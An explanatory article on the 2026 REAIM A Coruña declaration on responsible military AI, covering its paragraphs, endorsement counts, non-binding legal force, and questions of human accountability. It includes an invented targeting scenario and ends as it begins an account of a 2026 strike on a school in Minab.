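# The A Coruña declaration on military AI (REAIM 2026): what its principles say and ask of states

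## The A Coruña summit and the text it produced

The A Coruña declaration is a political text on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Thirty-five states endorsed it on 5 February 2026, the last day of a summit in A Coruña, a port in north-western Spain, and by July the total had reached 45. A state that endorses the declaration puts its name to it but takes on no legal duty, although news reports often call this "signing". The official title is *REAIM Pathways to Action*. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits that the Netherlands began with South Korea in 2023.

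### Military AI and the law that applies to it

The declaration does not define AI or its military use. Paragraph 22 lists "shared understandings" of what AI does across military applications among the things that still need work. In its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a usable definition of military AI as any use of AI in military systems and operations, including weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. This covers both software that predicts when a truck engine will fail and software that helps to pick a target.

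Most of the controversy concerns targets. A decision support system gives people analysis or suggestions, such as a list of possible targets, and leaves the decision to them. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, began as a system of this kind: its software searched drone footage for objects such as vehicles and marked them for a human analyst. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many warships carry one, a rapid-fire gun that in automatic mode finds an incoming missile by radar and shoots at it with no further order from the crew. (Guns like this are decades old, and an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI in the modern sense.)

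The two examples differ in when a person decides. With Maven, someone looks at a particular marked vehicle before anybody fires at it, whereas the gun's crew decides when switching it to automatic, before knowing which object it will hit. The difference is less clear in practice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), compared autonomous weapons with AI decision support for targeting and found that both affect people's role in targeting decisions. An officer who has a few seconds to accept or reject a suggestion still decides, but perhaps only nominally.

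The declaration devotes paragraph 12 to decision support but names autonomous weapons only in paragraph 3, in the title of a group of experts that discusses them. Its wider recommendations on AI-enabled weapons also cover autonomous weapons.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to every means and method of warfare, including AI. The ICRC names three of its central requirements. Distinction requires a force to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check a target and spare civilians. The states in A Coruña already had these obligations, which do not depend on the declaration.

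### From The Hague to A Coruña

Before 2023, states discussed military AI mostly in terms of lethal autonomous weapons. Their main forum was a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. The group has met regularly since 2016 and works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision. In 2019 it produced 11 non-binding principles on lethal autonomous weapons, but it had made little progress towards a ban by the first REAIM summit, according to Just Security's March 2023 analysis, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

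The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM to widen that conversation, according to *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, 2025). They broadened both the uses under discussion and the range of participants. The first summit, in The Hague on 15–16 February 2023, drew about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Anyone attending could join the panels. The governments then met behind closed doors, with 80 states present, but the organisers had not invited Russia.

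That summit ended with the REAIM Call to Action (2023), 25 points in which supporters recognise the benefits and dangers of military AI and encourage states to share knowledge and write national policies. Just Security judged it "relatively unspecific" about concrete measures. The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission of experts, whose tasks included clarifying how to define military AI. The United States presented its own text at the summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which has 12 guidelines and is not a REAIM document.

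South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Its outcome text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is usually known by its subtitle, the Blueprint for Action. Its 20 points set out principles for responsible use, including human accountability and appropriate human involvement, and outline how states might govern military AI in future. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the previous year had been more about shared understanding and that governments were now moving towards action (Joyce Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*).

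Spain hosted the third summit on 4–5 February 2026, after the organisers had first planned it for the second half of 2025. More than 1,000 people from some 85 delegations came to the congress centre in A Coruña, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), published in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa. The defence and foreign ministries ran the event jointly, and companies demonstrated AI tools in an exhibition area. Because of storms, the defence minister, Margarita Robles, missed the opening and the foreign minister did not attend.

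The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote on its *Summit 2026* page that the time had come to turn principles states had already agreed into "effective and tangible measures". In paragraph 7 of the declaration, the endorsers likewise say they are "convinced that the time has come" for this step. Most of the declaration therefore consists of recommendations for putting the earlier principles into practice, on matters such as testing, training, legal checks and the exchange of information.

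Outside REAIM, the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored two resolutions on military AI at the UN General Assembly, in 2024 and 2025, to bring the subject before a larger group of states. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) pointed out that by late November 2026 governments had still not agreed, in REAIM or at the UN, on what policy outcome they wanted.

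### How the declaration is built

The declaration has 28 numbered paragraphs, and the first seven are introductory. In paragraph 1 the endorsers say military AI could expose personnel to less danger, protect civilians better, and make decisions faster and better informed, but that it also carries risks of miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation. Paragraphs 2, 5 and 6 describe REAIM as a process led by states, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part, that is meant to contribute ideas to other talks. Paragraph 3 records developments at the UN since the Seoul summit. In paragraph 4 the endorsers "take note" of the report that the Global Commission published in September 2025. Diplomats use this phrase to acknowledge a document without adopting it.

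Paragraph 7 invites all stakeholders, including "States, industry, academia, civil society, and regional and international organizations", to take the steps listed in paragraphs 8 to 28 "as applicable". Each of those paragraphs begins with its own verb, such as uphold, develop, ensure, consider or encourage, and these verbs differ considerably in force. Because of the phrase "as applicable", readers must work out which paragraphs apply to them. A university, for example, can take part in research on AI security (paragraph 25) but has no rules of engagement to revise (paragraph 19).

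These 21 operative paragraphs are the recommendations of the declaration, and they fall under four headings.

Paragraphs 8 to 12 deal with law and general practice. They open with compliance with international law and a "responsible by design" approach, which means applying the principles at every stage of a system's life cycle, from planning to retirement. Paragraph 10 keeps responsibility with states and individuals, and warns against accountability gaps, where harm occurs and nobody can properly answer for it. Paragraph 11 covers technical weaknesses such as bias and poor explainability. It also refers to advances that may outpace methods of checking, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". Paragraph 12 is about human judgement.

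The longest part, paragraphs 13 to 21, contains the measures for each state to take at home:

- training for the people who operate AI systems and for their commanders (13);
- risk assessment before use (14), and testing (15);
- legal review, a state's check that a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful (16);
- protection of data against theft or tampering (17), and records that allow somebody to reconstruct later what a system did (18);
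- procedures that keep people accountable for decisions (19), and clear chains of command (20);
- a national focal point, for example a Chief Responsible AI Officer (21).

Only paragraphs 22 to 24 are about how states deal with one another. Paragraph 23 is the most detailed, with four lettered items on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as sharing information on national policy, that lower the risk of states misreading each other. Paragraph 24 is about help for countries with less expertise. Paragraphs 25 to 28 are about industry, academia and civil society. They cover joint research, making national companies aware of the three REAIM texts, the design of user interfaces, and a request to the hosts of later summits to strengthen links with industry.

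### Where the number 20 comes from

The declaration contains no list of 20 principles, though many people will have seen that number in the press. Reuters reported that the endorsing countries had "signed a commitment to 20 principles on AI", in a story that Dawn published as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Reuters did not explain its count.

The most likely explanation is that someone counted paragraphs 8 to 27 as the recommendations, which gives 20, and left out paragraph 28. That paragraph is a request to future REAIM hosts and the wider REAIM community, so it gives a defence ministry little to carry out. This is an inference, and the 2024 Blueprint offers another possible origin, since it has 20 numbered points and a reporter could have carried the figure over. But details in the Reuters story, such as chains of command and the condition "where consistent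 with national security", match the 2026 text and are absent from the Blueprint, so a mix-up is less likely.

"Recommendations" is a more accurate term for paragraphs 13 to 28 than "principles", and all three headings above them use it. In paragraph 7, the principles are those of the 2023 and 2024 texts, and the new paragraphs are steps towards applying them. The declaration does not keep strictly to this distinction, as paragraph 26 refers to the "approaches and principles" of all three documents.

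### Endorsements over time

On the closing day, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the declaration. Reuters called this around a third, though it is closer to two-fifths. Three weeks later, on 26 February, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) put the count at 40. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 names on 5 July 2026. The list is introduced with "As of today", so it may grow.

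Both earlier texts had the support of more states. Seoul's had 61, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Accounts vary for The Hague. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, spoke of more than 60 countries in his *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), and Reuters reported the same number, but the official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names. The list is better evidence than a round number in a closing speech, and Just Security also gave 57.

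| Summit | States taking part | Endorsements | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 | 57 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | no | yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 by July | no | no |

The attendance figure for Seoul is the number of nations that sent government representatives, from Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024); the South Korean ministry put it at "over 90". More states came to A Coruña than joined the governmental meeting in The Hague, so low attendance cannot explain the drop in endorsement in 2026. The share of attending states willing to endorse fell from about 70 per cent in 2023 to 41 per cent on the closing day in Spain. Delegates in A Coruña linked the reluctance partly to strained relations between the United States and its European allies.

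Published accounts of China's record conflict. Reuters wrote in February 2026 that around 60 nations, "excluding China", had endorsed a blueprint at the two earlier summits, while RSIS reports that China endorsed the 2023 text and declined the 2024 one. RSIS is right. China is on the official Dutch list, and Reuters itself reported China's support at the time, in the story that ran as the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, and again in Lee's report from Seoul. Reuters seems to have conflated the two summits in its 2026 story. China therefore stopped endorsing REAIM texts after the first summit and the United States after the second, which makes the A Coruña declaration the first of the three texts that neither country endorsed.

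The group of supporting states also changed more than the totals did. Of the 45 states on the Spanish list in July, 33 had endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and 12 had not. The other 24 of the Call's 57 original supporters were not on the list.

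## What endorsing the declaration commits a state to

By endorsing the declaration, the 45 states on the Spanish list gave political support to a set of steps, many of them cautiously worded, but took on no new legal duty. A text's legal force is separate from the strength of its wording, and a non-binding text can still make very demanding recommendations.

### How a political declaration differs from a treaty

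A political declaration, unlike a treaty, creates no obligations under international law. A state that breaks a treaty is responsible to the other parties, which can demand that it stop and make amends, and can sometimes take it to court. Many governments also need their parliament's approval to join a treaty, but not to endorse a political declaration. The United States, in a submission to the International Law Commission, described this flexibility as a principal benefit, because governments can "make political commitments" with minimal procedure.

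The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that helps to codify international law, took up non-binding texts in 2023. Under its provisional conclusions of 2026, whether a text binds depends on what the participants intended. According to Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, an explicit statement that the text does not bind them is "normally sufficient" to settle the question. The A Coruña text contains no such statement. That does not make it binding, but lawyers have to work out the participants' intention from the wording and circumstances as a whole.

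The declaration's wording and provisions indicate that it is not legally binding. The United States keeps "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts, and a treaty-law handbook that it cites adds "undertake" to the words most states avoid in non-binding ones. The declaration does not use "shall" or "agree", and it has no provisions on ratification or the settlement of disputes. "Undertake" appears once, in paragraph 23, where it means "carry out" and is qualified by "on a voluntary basis". The declaration also fits a category in the law of Spain, the host country. Spain's 2014 act on treaties describes an agreement that is not a source of international obligations as "non-normative", according to a report by a special rapporteur of the International Law Commission.

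The title "declaration" alone would not have settled whether the document is legally binding. In Cameroon v. Nigeria (2002), the International Court of Justice held that Nigeria was bound by a joint declaration that traced a boundary. In Bolivia v. Chile (2018), by contrast, the court called certain diplomatic remarks "politically significant" but found no duty to negotiate. Vague wording does not settle the question either. The law-journal article *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* cites jurists who pointed out that binding agreements also contain vague provisions. For example, a treaty that required states to "consider" risk assessments would still impose a legal duty, though a small one.

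### If an endorser ignores it

If an endorsing state puts a targeting system into service without the "structured training and familiarisation phase" in paragraph 13, no other state can claim a breach. The declaration sets no deadlines, requires no reports and creates no body to review progress, so nobody checks. Opposition politicians, allies and journalists can cite paragraph 13 against the government, and the consequences of ignoring it depend largely on whether they do.

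Suppose the crew misreads the system's output and fires on a crowded market. The attack may violate international humanitarian law, and the state would have to answer for it whether or not it had endorsed the declaration. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, his statement as chair of the commission's drafting committee, Fife (2026) reported a suggestion to emphasise in the official commentary that participants in a non-binding text remain bound by the rest of international law.

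Such a text can still have indirect legal effects. Santalova wrote that some members of the commission said it can help interpret treaties, contribute to customary law (the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law), and serve as a step towards a treaty. They were more cautious about estoppel, the rule that can stop a state from going back on a position others have relied on.

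The first two effects are probably small for the A Coruña text. Under the law of treaties, later practice carries full weight in interpreting a treaty only if it establishes the agreement of the parties. Almost every state is a party to the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so endorsement by 45 states does not establish that agreement. Customary law requires states to act out of a sense of legal duty, and a declaration that only invites them to act is poor evidence of that.

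A government can also give a recommendation legal force at home. For example, if a defence ministry writes the record-keeping in paragraph 18 into a purchase contract, the supplier is contractually required to keep the records.

### Paragraph 7 and the word "invite"

In paragraph 7, the endorsers "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to carry out all 21 recommendations that follow. Paragraph 13 is therefore an invitation to everyone concerned to ensure that personnel receive training, not a promise by the endorsers to ensure it. The words "we commit" do not appear anywhere in the REAIM declaration.

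Paragraph 7 invites "states" without limiting the term to endorsers, so China and the United States, which declined to endorse the declaration, received the same invitation as Spain. But an endorser has agreed that it is time to act, so critics can fairly accuse it of inconsistency if it then does nothing.

The drafters could have used firmer language without making the text binding. In March 2023 the State Department (2023) described the US Political Declaration as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines" and added that the United States "has committed to fulfilling all of these best practices". Paragraph 7 stops short of that kind of political commitment.

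The same paragraph also invites companies and universities to take the listed steps themselves. This goes further than the 2023 Call to Action, from the summit hosted by the Dutch government, which invited the private sector, academia and civil society to join the discussions and promote responsible AI. A manufacturer could act directly on several of the steps, such as designing for responsible use from the start (paragraph 9), testing (15), protecting data (17) and improving user interfaces (27).

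Much of the declaration is written for governments. Paragraph 26 refers to "our respective national industrial ecosystems", which only states have. Paragraph 10 places responsibility on "States and individuals" without mentioning companies. The declaration gives little detail on how a company could follow it.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has begun working on that detail. In October 2026 its director, Robin Geiss, announced "practical, voluntary guidelines" on responsible conduct by industry, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). He argued that companies' design and development decisions determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate within the law.

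### How strongly each recommendation is worded

The declaration does not rank its recommendations, so any ranking is partly a matter of judgement. A reasonable one starts with verbs that call for a result or a definite act, then verbs that call only for effort, then suggestions, and last, statements of opinion that call for no particular act. The phrase "as applicable" in paragraph 7 qualifies every row.

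| Force | Para. | Verb | Subject | Further qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result or definite act | 8 | uphold | compliance with international law | "applicable" law; "as required" |
| | 10 | ensure | accountability of states and individuals | consistent with their legal obligations |
| | 13 | ensure | training, and a role for personnel in development | "relevant" personnel; "appropriate" training |
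| | 16 | conduct | legal reviews | consistent with existing obligations and national procedures |
| | 18 | maintain | audit trails and documentation | none |
| | 19 | identify and adopt | procedures for accountability | "appropriate"; rules of engagement "where relevant" |
| Effort | 9 | develop and promote | "responsible by design" approach | none |
| | 15 | promote, integrate | testing | certification "where appropriate" |
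| | 17 | strengthen | protection of data | none |
| | 22 | develop | shared understandings of what AI does | none |
| | 23 | undertake | confidence-building measures | "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate" |
| | 24 | promote | help for countries with less expertise | different national contexts |
| | 25 | participate in and support | joint initiatives and research | none |
| | 26 | engage, raise awareness | national industry | none |
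| Suggestion | 14 | consider | risk assessments | none |
| | 20 | encourage | clear chains of command | supporting measures only to "consider" |
| | 21 | encourage | a national focal point | "or equivalent" |
| | 27 | invite | work by industry on user interfaces | none |
| | 28 | call on | future REAIM hosts | none |
| Opinion | 11 | recognise | technical weaknesses and risks | none |
| | 12 | emphasise | that AI should support human judgement, not replace it | "appropriate" human involvement |

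A paragraph's opening verb can be a poor guide to how much a state must do. Paragraph 23 opens with "undertake", but three of its four lettered items begin with encouraging, exploring or considering something, and information-sharing is subject to national security. Paragraph 16 uses a firm verb, "conduct", but its qualifier lets a state with few existing obligations argue that it need do little. Paragraph 18 has no qualifier of its own, and a force that takes it seriously has to keep records on every AI system from design to retirement and have a way to report incidents.

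Paragraph 14 is the hardest to classify because its wording is inconsistent. It invites stakeholders to "consider risk assessments" before deployment "and to regularly update such assessments". Updating an assessment presupposes that somebody has carried one out, but the paragraph only asks stakeholders to consider one. A cautious ministry can cite "consider" to avoid committing to assessments, while one that wants to do more can cite the request for regular updates.

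Press summaries lose most of these differences. The Reuters story in Dawn called the text a "commitment", which is stronger than an invitation, and said that countries "agreed" to it, a word that government lawyers tend to avoid for texts of this kind. It correctly described the text as non-binding and as "encouraging" clear chains of command. But it listed the importance of risk assessments, testing and training as though all three had equal weight, while the declaration uses "ensure" for training, "promote" for testing and "consider" for risk assessments.

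### What existing law already required

Paragraph 8 is the clearest case of a recommendation that adds no duty. It calls on stakeholders to uphold "applicable international law", including international humanitarian law and human rights law, which states must do whether or not they endorse the declaration. Governments have long disagreed about how far human rights law governs what their forces do abroad or in armed conflict, but because the paragraph refers only to "applicable" law, they can all accept it without changing their position.

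Paragraphs 10 and 16, which are also firmly worded, rest largely on existing law too. States and individuals could already be responsible for unlawful acts, although paragraph 10's call to avoid accountability gaps goes somewhat further. Many states already have a treaty duty to carry out the legal reviews in paragraph 16. Three of the six strongest recommendations therefore mostly repeat what the law requires.

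The other three are on training, audit trails and procedures for accountability, and they are probably the most demanding new part of the text. States must already instruct their forces in the law of armed conflict, but no general treaty tells them to run a familiarisation phase for each AI system or to keep its records across its life cycle. The same is true of most of the weaker recommendations, including the focal point in paragraph 21 and the outreach in paragraph 26. (A force that skipped testing might still struggle to show afterwards that it had taken feasible precautions to spare civilians, so paragraph 15 is not wholly separate from the law.)

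Governments disagree about where existing law ends. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that in the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons, most states supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but could not agree on its legal basis. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law already implies such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance on how to comply with that law. Paragraph 12 raises a similar problem for decision support. Austria and Pakistan, both on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of endorsers, may well think a sentence in it reflects a legal rule, while other endorsers regard it as policy.

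### Whether a non-binding text changes anything

Sceptics object that states endorse such texts when this demands nothing of them, then drop them when complying becomes a burden. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), some states think diplomatic initiatives on military AI and autonomous weapons have failed to produce meaningful outcomes while the technology moves ahead. Many want binding law, starting with autonomous weapons. The A Coruña text is open to the sceptics' objection because it invites states to act instead of having them promise to, and it includes no means of checking what they do.

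Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even though the declaration was non-binding. Their hesitation suggests that officials expected somebody to hold the wording against them later. This is only moderate evidence, because delegates also blamed transatlantic tensions, and a government may decline to endorse a document for reasons unrelated to its contents. RSIS also treats endorsement as meaningful, calling it a "barometer" of support for limits on military AI.

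Defenders of soft law, or non-binding norms, also argue that it helps states reach treaties later. The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948 as a non-binding text. States turned most of its contents into two treaties, which they adopted in 1966 and which entered into force in 1976, 28 years after the Universal Declaration.

No norm on military AI has got that far. The closest are the principles that the group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons agreed in 2019. Under one of them, people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Paragraph 10 of the declaration contains much the same idea. In 2023 states gave the group a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. From 2024 its Dutch chair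 developed a "rolling text" for this, which includes a section on accountability and responsibility. Most states in the talks also accepted that the human control needed for lawful use depends on the context, as the 2019 principles had already recognised.

In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The principles had therefore gone from a list of agreed sentences to widely supported draft provisions, but they were still not law. It is hard to know how much of this the 2019 text caused, since many of the same governments had wanted a treaty for years.

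By July 2026 the United States had suspended its own efforts on the US Political Declaration, despite what Just Security called "considerable traction among like-minded states". In 2023 the State Department had said that it would be important for states to back their public commitments with action. The declaration was never binding, so the suspension broke no legal obligation. Other governments can still follow its guidelines, but the process depended heavily on the United States.

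REAIM is less exposed to that risk, because a different country hosts each summit. But it has no mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, unlike the experts on autonomous weapons, who have had one since 2023. Its ideas can become part of a treaty only if states take them up in another forum. The endorsers seem to accept this, since in paragraph 2 they describe REAIM as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas" that complement parallel initiatives.

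## Human responsibility and the chain of command

The endorsers state in paragraph 10 of the REAIM text who must answer for what military AI does. Paragraphs 18 to 20 list records and procedures that would let somebody check afterwards.

### What paragraph 10 covers

Paragraph 10 calls on stakeholders to ensure that states and individuals "remain accountable" for their decisions throughout a system's life cycle. It recognises that they, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility, and it ends with a call to avoid accountability gaps. An officer or government that follows this paragraph cannot defend a strike by saying that the software recommended it.

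The declaration uses "accountable" and "responsible" without defining either. In ordinary usage, people are responsible for an act if it is properly theirs to answer for, and accountable if someone can make them explain it and face the consequences. A person can therefore be responsible for something for decades without being called to account.

The paragraph covers all "AI military capabilities", whereas the similar principle that the experts on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 covered only weapons. So if maintenance software clears a helicopter with a cracked gearbox for flight and the crew dies, somebody has to answer for the decision to rely on that software, just as somebody would for a strike.

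Paragraph 10 also covers omissions, such as a data clerk failing to update a map or a commander leaving a system running after reading several reports of false alarms. The law generally treats an omission as wrongful only if the person had a duty to act, so this part of the paragraph works only where somebody has assigned that duty beforehand.

"Individuals" can include civilian officials and a manufacturer's engineers as well as soldiers. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence ministry similarly wanted rules to define responsibility along the entire chain of command and throughout the life cycle of AI weapon systems, according to heise's *Artificial Intelligence*.

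### Four kinds of responsibility

The phrase "legal and ethical responsibility" combines several things that have different conditions.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers' actions in that capacity are attributable to their state even if they exceed their orders, and whether or not they used software. A state can be responsible even if no guilty individual is identified, and a responsible state owes full reparation. But under humanitarian law, attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a state that took all feasible precautions and still hit civilians by honest mistake may not have breached any obligation.

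**Individual criminal responsibility** requires a crime, a link between the person and that crime, and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Other courts have accepted less. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones, in which the attacker knows of a risk and accepts it, but not negligent ones. An operator who carelessly misreads a screen is therefore not normally a war criminal, though a court martial might convict them of neglecting their duty.

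Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable only if they had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and software does not count as a subordinate. If a system picks the wrong target and no person had a guilty mind, prosecutors cannot use command responsibility and would have to charge the commander directly for the decision to use the system.

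**Ethical responsibility** does not depend on a court and covers more people. Philosophers usually hold a person responsible only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A designer or a minister far from the battlefield can meet those conditions, and carelessness can be enough for blame.

Paragraph 10 leaves all these thresholds where they were, because it asks for accountability "consistent with" existing obligations under international law.

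### The argument that nobody is responsible

The idea of a gap comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who described it in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He was writing about learning machines in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which means that they can predict its behaviour well enough and can influence it.
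2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on what it picks up in use as well as on its original program.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore fully predict or control it.
4. So for some of the harm such machines cause, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

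Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007) and added the moral premise that a war can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the armed force about the system's limits, and that the more autonomous the system is, the less its choices can be attributed to them. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, because the order to deploy the aircraft did not determine which people it would attack. Punishing the machine would make no sense, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

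The gap looks smaller with a decision support system, but if the operator's approval is only nominal, the first premise is a problem there too.

Many critics reject that first premise. A commander may be unable to predict what a system will do and still have full control over whether to deploy it. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if they could not have predicted which one. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that the absence of human control over a particular engagement does not mean that no human is responsible for it. On this view, commanders who deploy a system they do not understand are responsible for that decision, because they knew their ignorance was a risk.

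This is a good ethical answer to Sparrow and fits paragraph 10 well, but it is less complete in criminal law. If tests had shown a system to be very reliable and it then failed in a new way, the commander accepted no particular risk and was not reckless. Commanders also rarely choose their equipment. If a ministry bought the system and ordered units to use it, much of the blame belongs above the commander.

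Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted in 2016 that some deaths may have no culprit, and argued that this need not be unjust. Engineers build bridges to a tolerance, and a bridge that met a reasonable standard can still collapse. The people who set the standard and those who must meet it are responsible for doing so properly. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That would settle who is held accountable, but it could mean punishing someone who did nothing wrong.

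Responsibility can also disappear in an older and more ordinary way, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a decision that none seems to have done enough to deserve blame. AI adds more contributors, including the people who label data, test models and maintain databases. Good records and clearly assigned jobs can greatly reduce this problem, but they do much less about Matthias's, which arises because the machine is unpredictable. The declaration's practical measures mostly address the problem of many hands.

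### Records, rules and investigations

Paragraph 18 recommends audit trails and documentation "across the life cycle". An audit trail is a time-stamped record of what a system received, what it produced and what people did with the result. For an AI system, it also has to include the model version and the state of the data at that moment, because both may have changed by the time anyone investigates. A log of only the final decision is of little use, because investigators also need to know what the operator saw on the screen.

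The same paragraph mentions incident reporting and lessons learned. These matter most for mistakes that hurt nobody, such as a false alarm that an operator caught. If the operator reports it, the next unit can watch for the same fault, and no senior officer can later claim that the problem was unknown.

Under paragraph 19, armed forces would write accountability into their working rules, from doctrine (general guidance on how they fight) to "Tactics, Techniques and Procedures" (step-by-step instructions). Rules of engagement, the orders that define when and how personnel may use force, could for example require a second source besides the AI system before anybody approves a target in a town, and name the rank that must approve it. The paragraph also covers the system's design. A programmer can, for example, design the software to pass on a target only after a named person has entered a reason.

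Paragraph 20 encourages clear chains of command and control, "to ensure individual responsibility". Armed forces already have chains of command for operations, but the paragraph also covers "relevant functions across the life cycles", so that an identifiable person is in charge of the training data, the test results and the decision to keep an ageing system in service. The people in these roles often work for other agencies, and the commander who depends on their work has no authority over them.

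The rest of paragraph 20 lists measures to consider, including digital forensics and after-action reviews. Digital forensics is the recovery of data from computers and its preservation in a way that lets others trust that nobody has altered it. In an after-action review, a unit compares what it planned with what happened and asks why. The paragraph lists these reviews alongside investigations but does not address how the two can conflict, since people speak less freely if their words may lead to a trial. After serious crashes, the US Air Force handles this by running a confidential inquiry to prevent further accidents and a separate one for legal and public use.

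### An invented strike

Suppose an army uses a decision support system to find targets in a town. The system marks a building as an ammunition store because lorries arrive there every night. An aid agency actually rented the building eleven days ago to store flour, and has sent the coordinates to the army's liaison office. An operator looks at the suggestion for 40 seconds and forwards it to a colonel, who approves it. A missile kills 14 aid workers.

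| Who | What an investigator would ask | Where to look | Para. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Did the company know that the model confused food lorries with military ones? | Records of training data and tests; fault reports from other customers | 18 |
| Test team | Had it cleared the system for towns, or only for open country? | Test documentation and the list of approved uses | 18 |
| Liaison office | When did the agency's message arrive, and whose job was it to enter it? | Message log; history of changes to the database; assignment of duties | 18, 20 |
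| Operator | What was on the screen, and what did the operator check? | Stored copy of the display; log of actions | 18, 19 |
| Colonel | Did the rules require a second source, and was there one? | Rules of engagement; record of the approval | 19, 20 |
| Higher command | Had other units reported the same mistake? | Incident reports and the replies to them | 18 |

Who is responsible, and in what way, depends on what the investigators find. Suppose they learn from the message log that the coordinates reached the liaison office at once but went unread for ten days. That is an omission by people outside the colonel's unit. The state has probably failed to take feasible precautions and owes reparation. The clerk was careless, but carelessness seldom amounts to a war crime, and the colonel may have done nothing wrong.

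Suppose the incident file contains four reports of the same confusion over lorries, and the colonel had read them all but still approved the strike based only on the system's output. A prosecutor could argue that the colonel knew of the risk and accepted it. If a court agreed that this was a crime, the general who had received the same reports and let the colonel carry on might be liable under command responsibility.

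The files may also all be in order, and the model may have failed in a way that no test could reasonably have revealed. This would be the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe, and perhaps no individual would deserve blame. The records would still be useful, because without them the colonel in the second version could give the same explanation and nobody could disprove it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

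On 28 February 2026, 23 days after the summit closed, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and established that at least one US missile hit the school that day. The number of dead is uncertain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media have put the total at 168.

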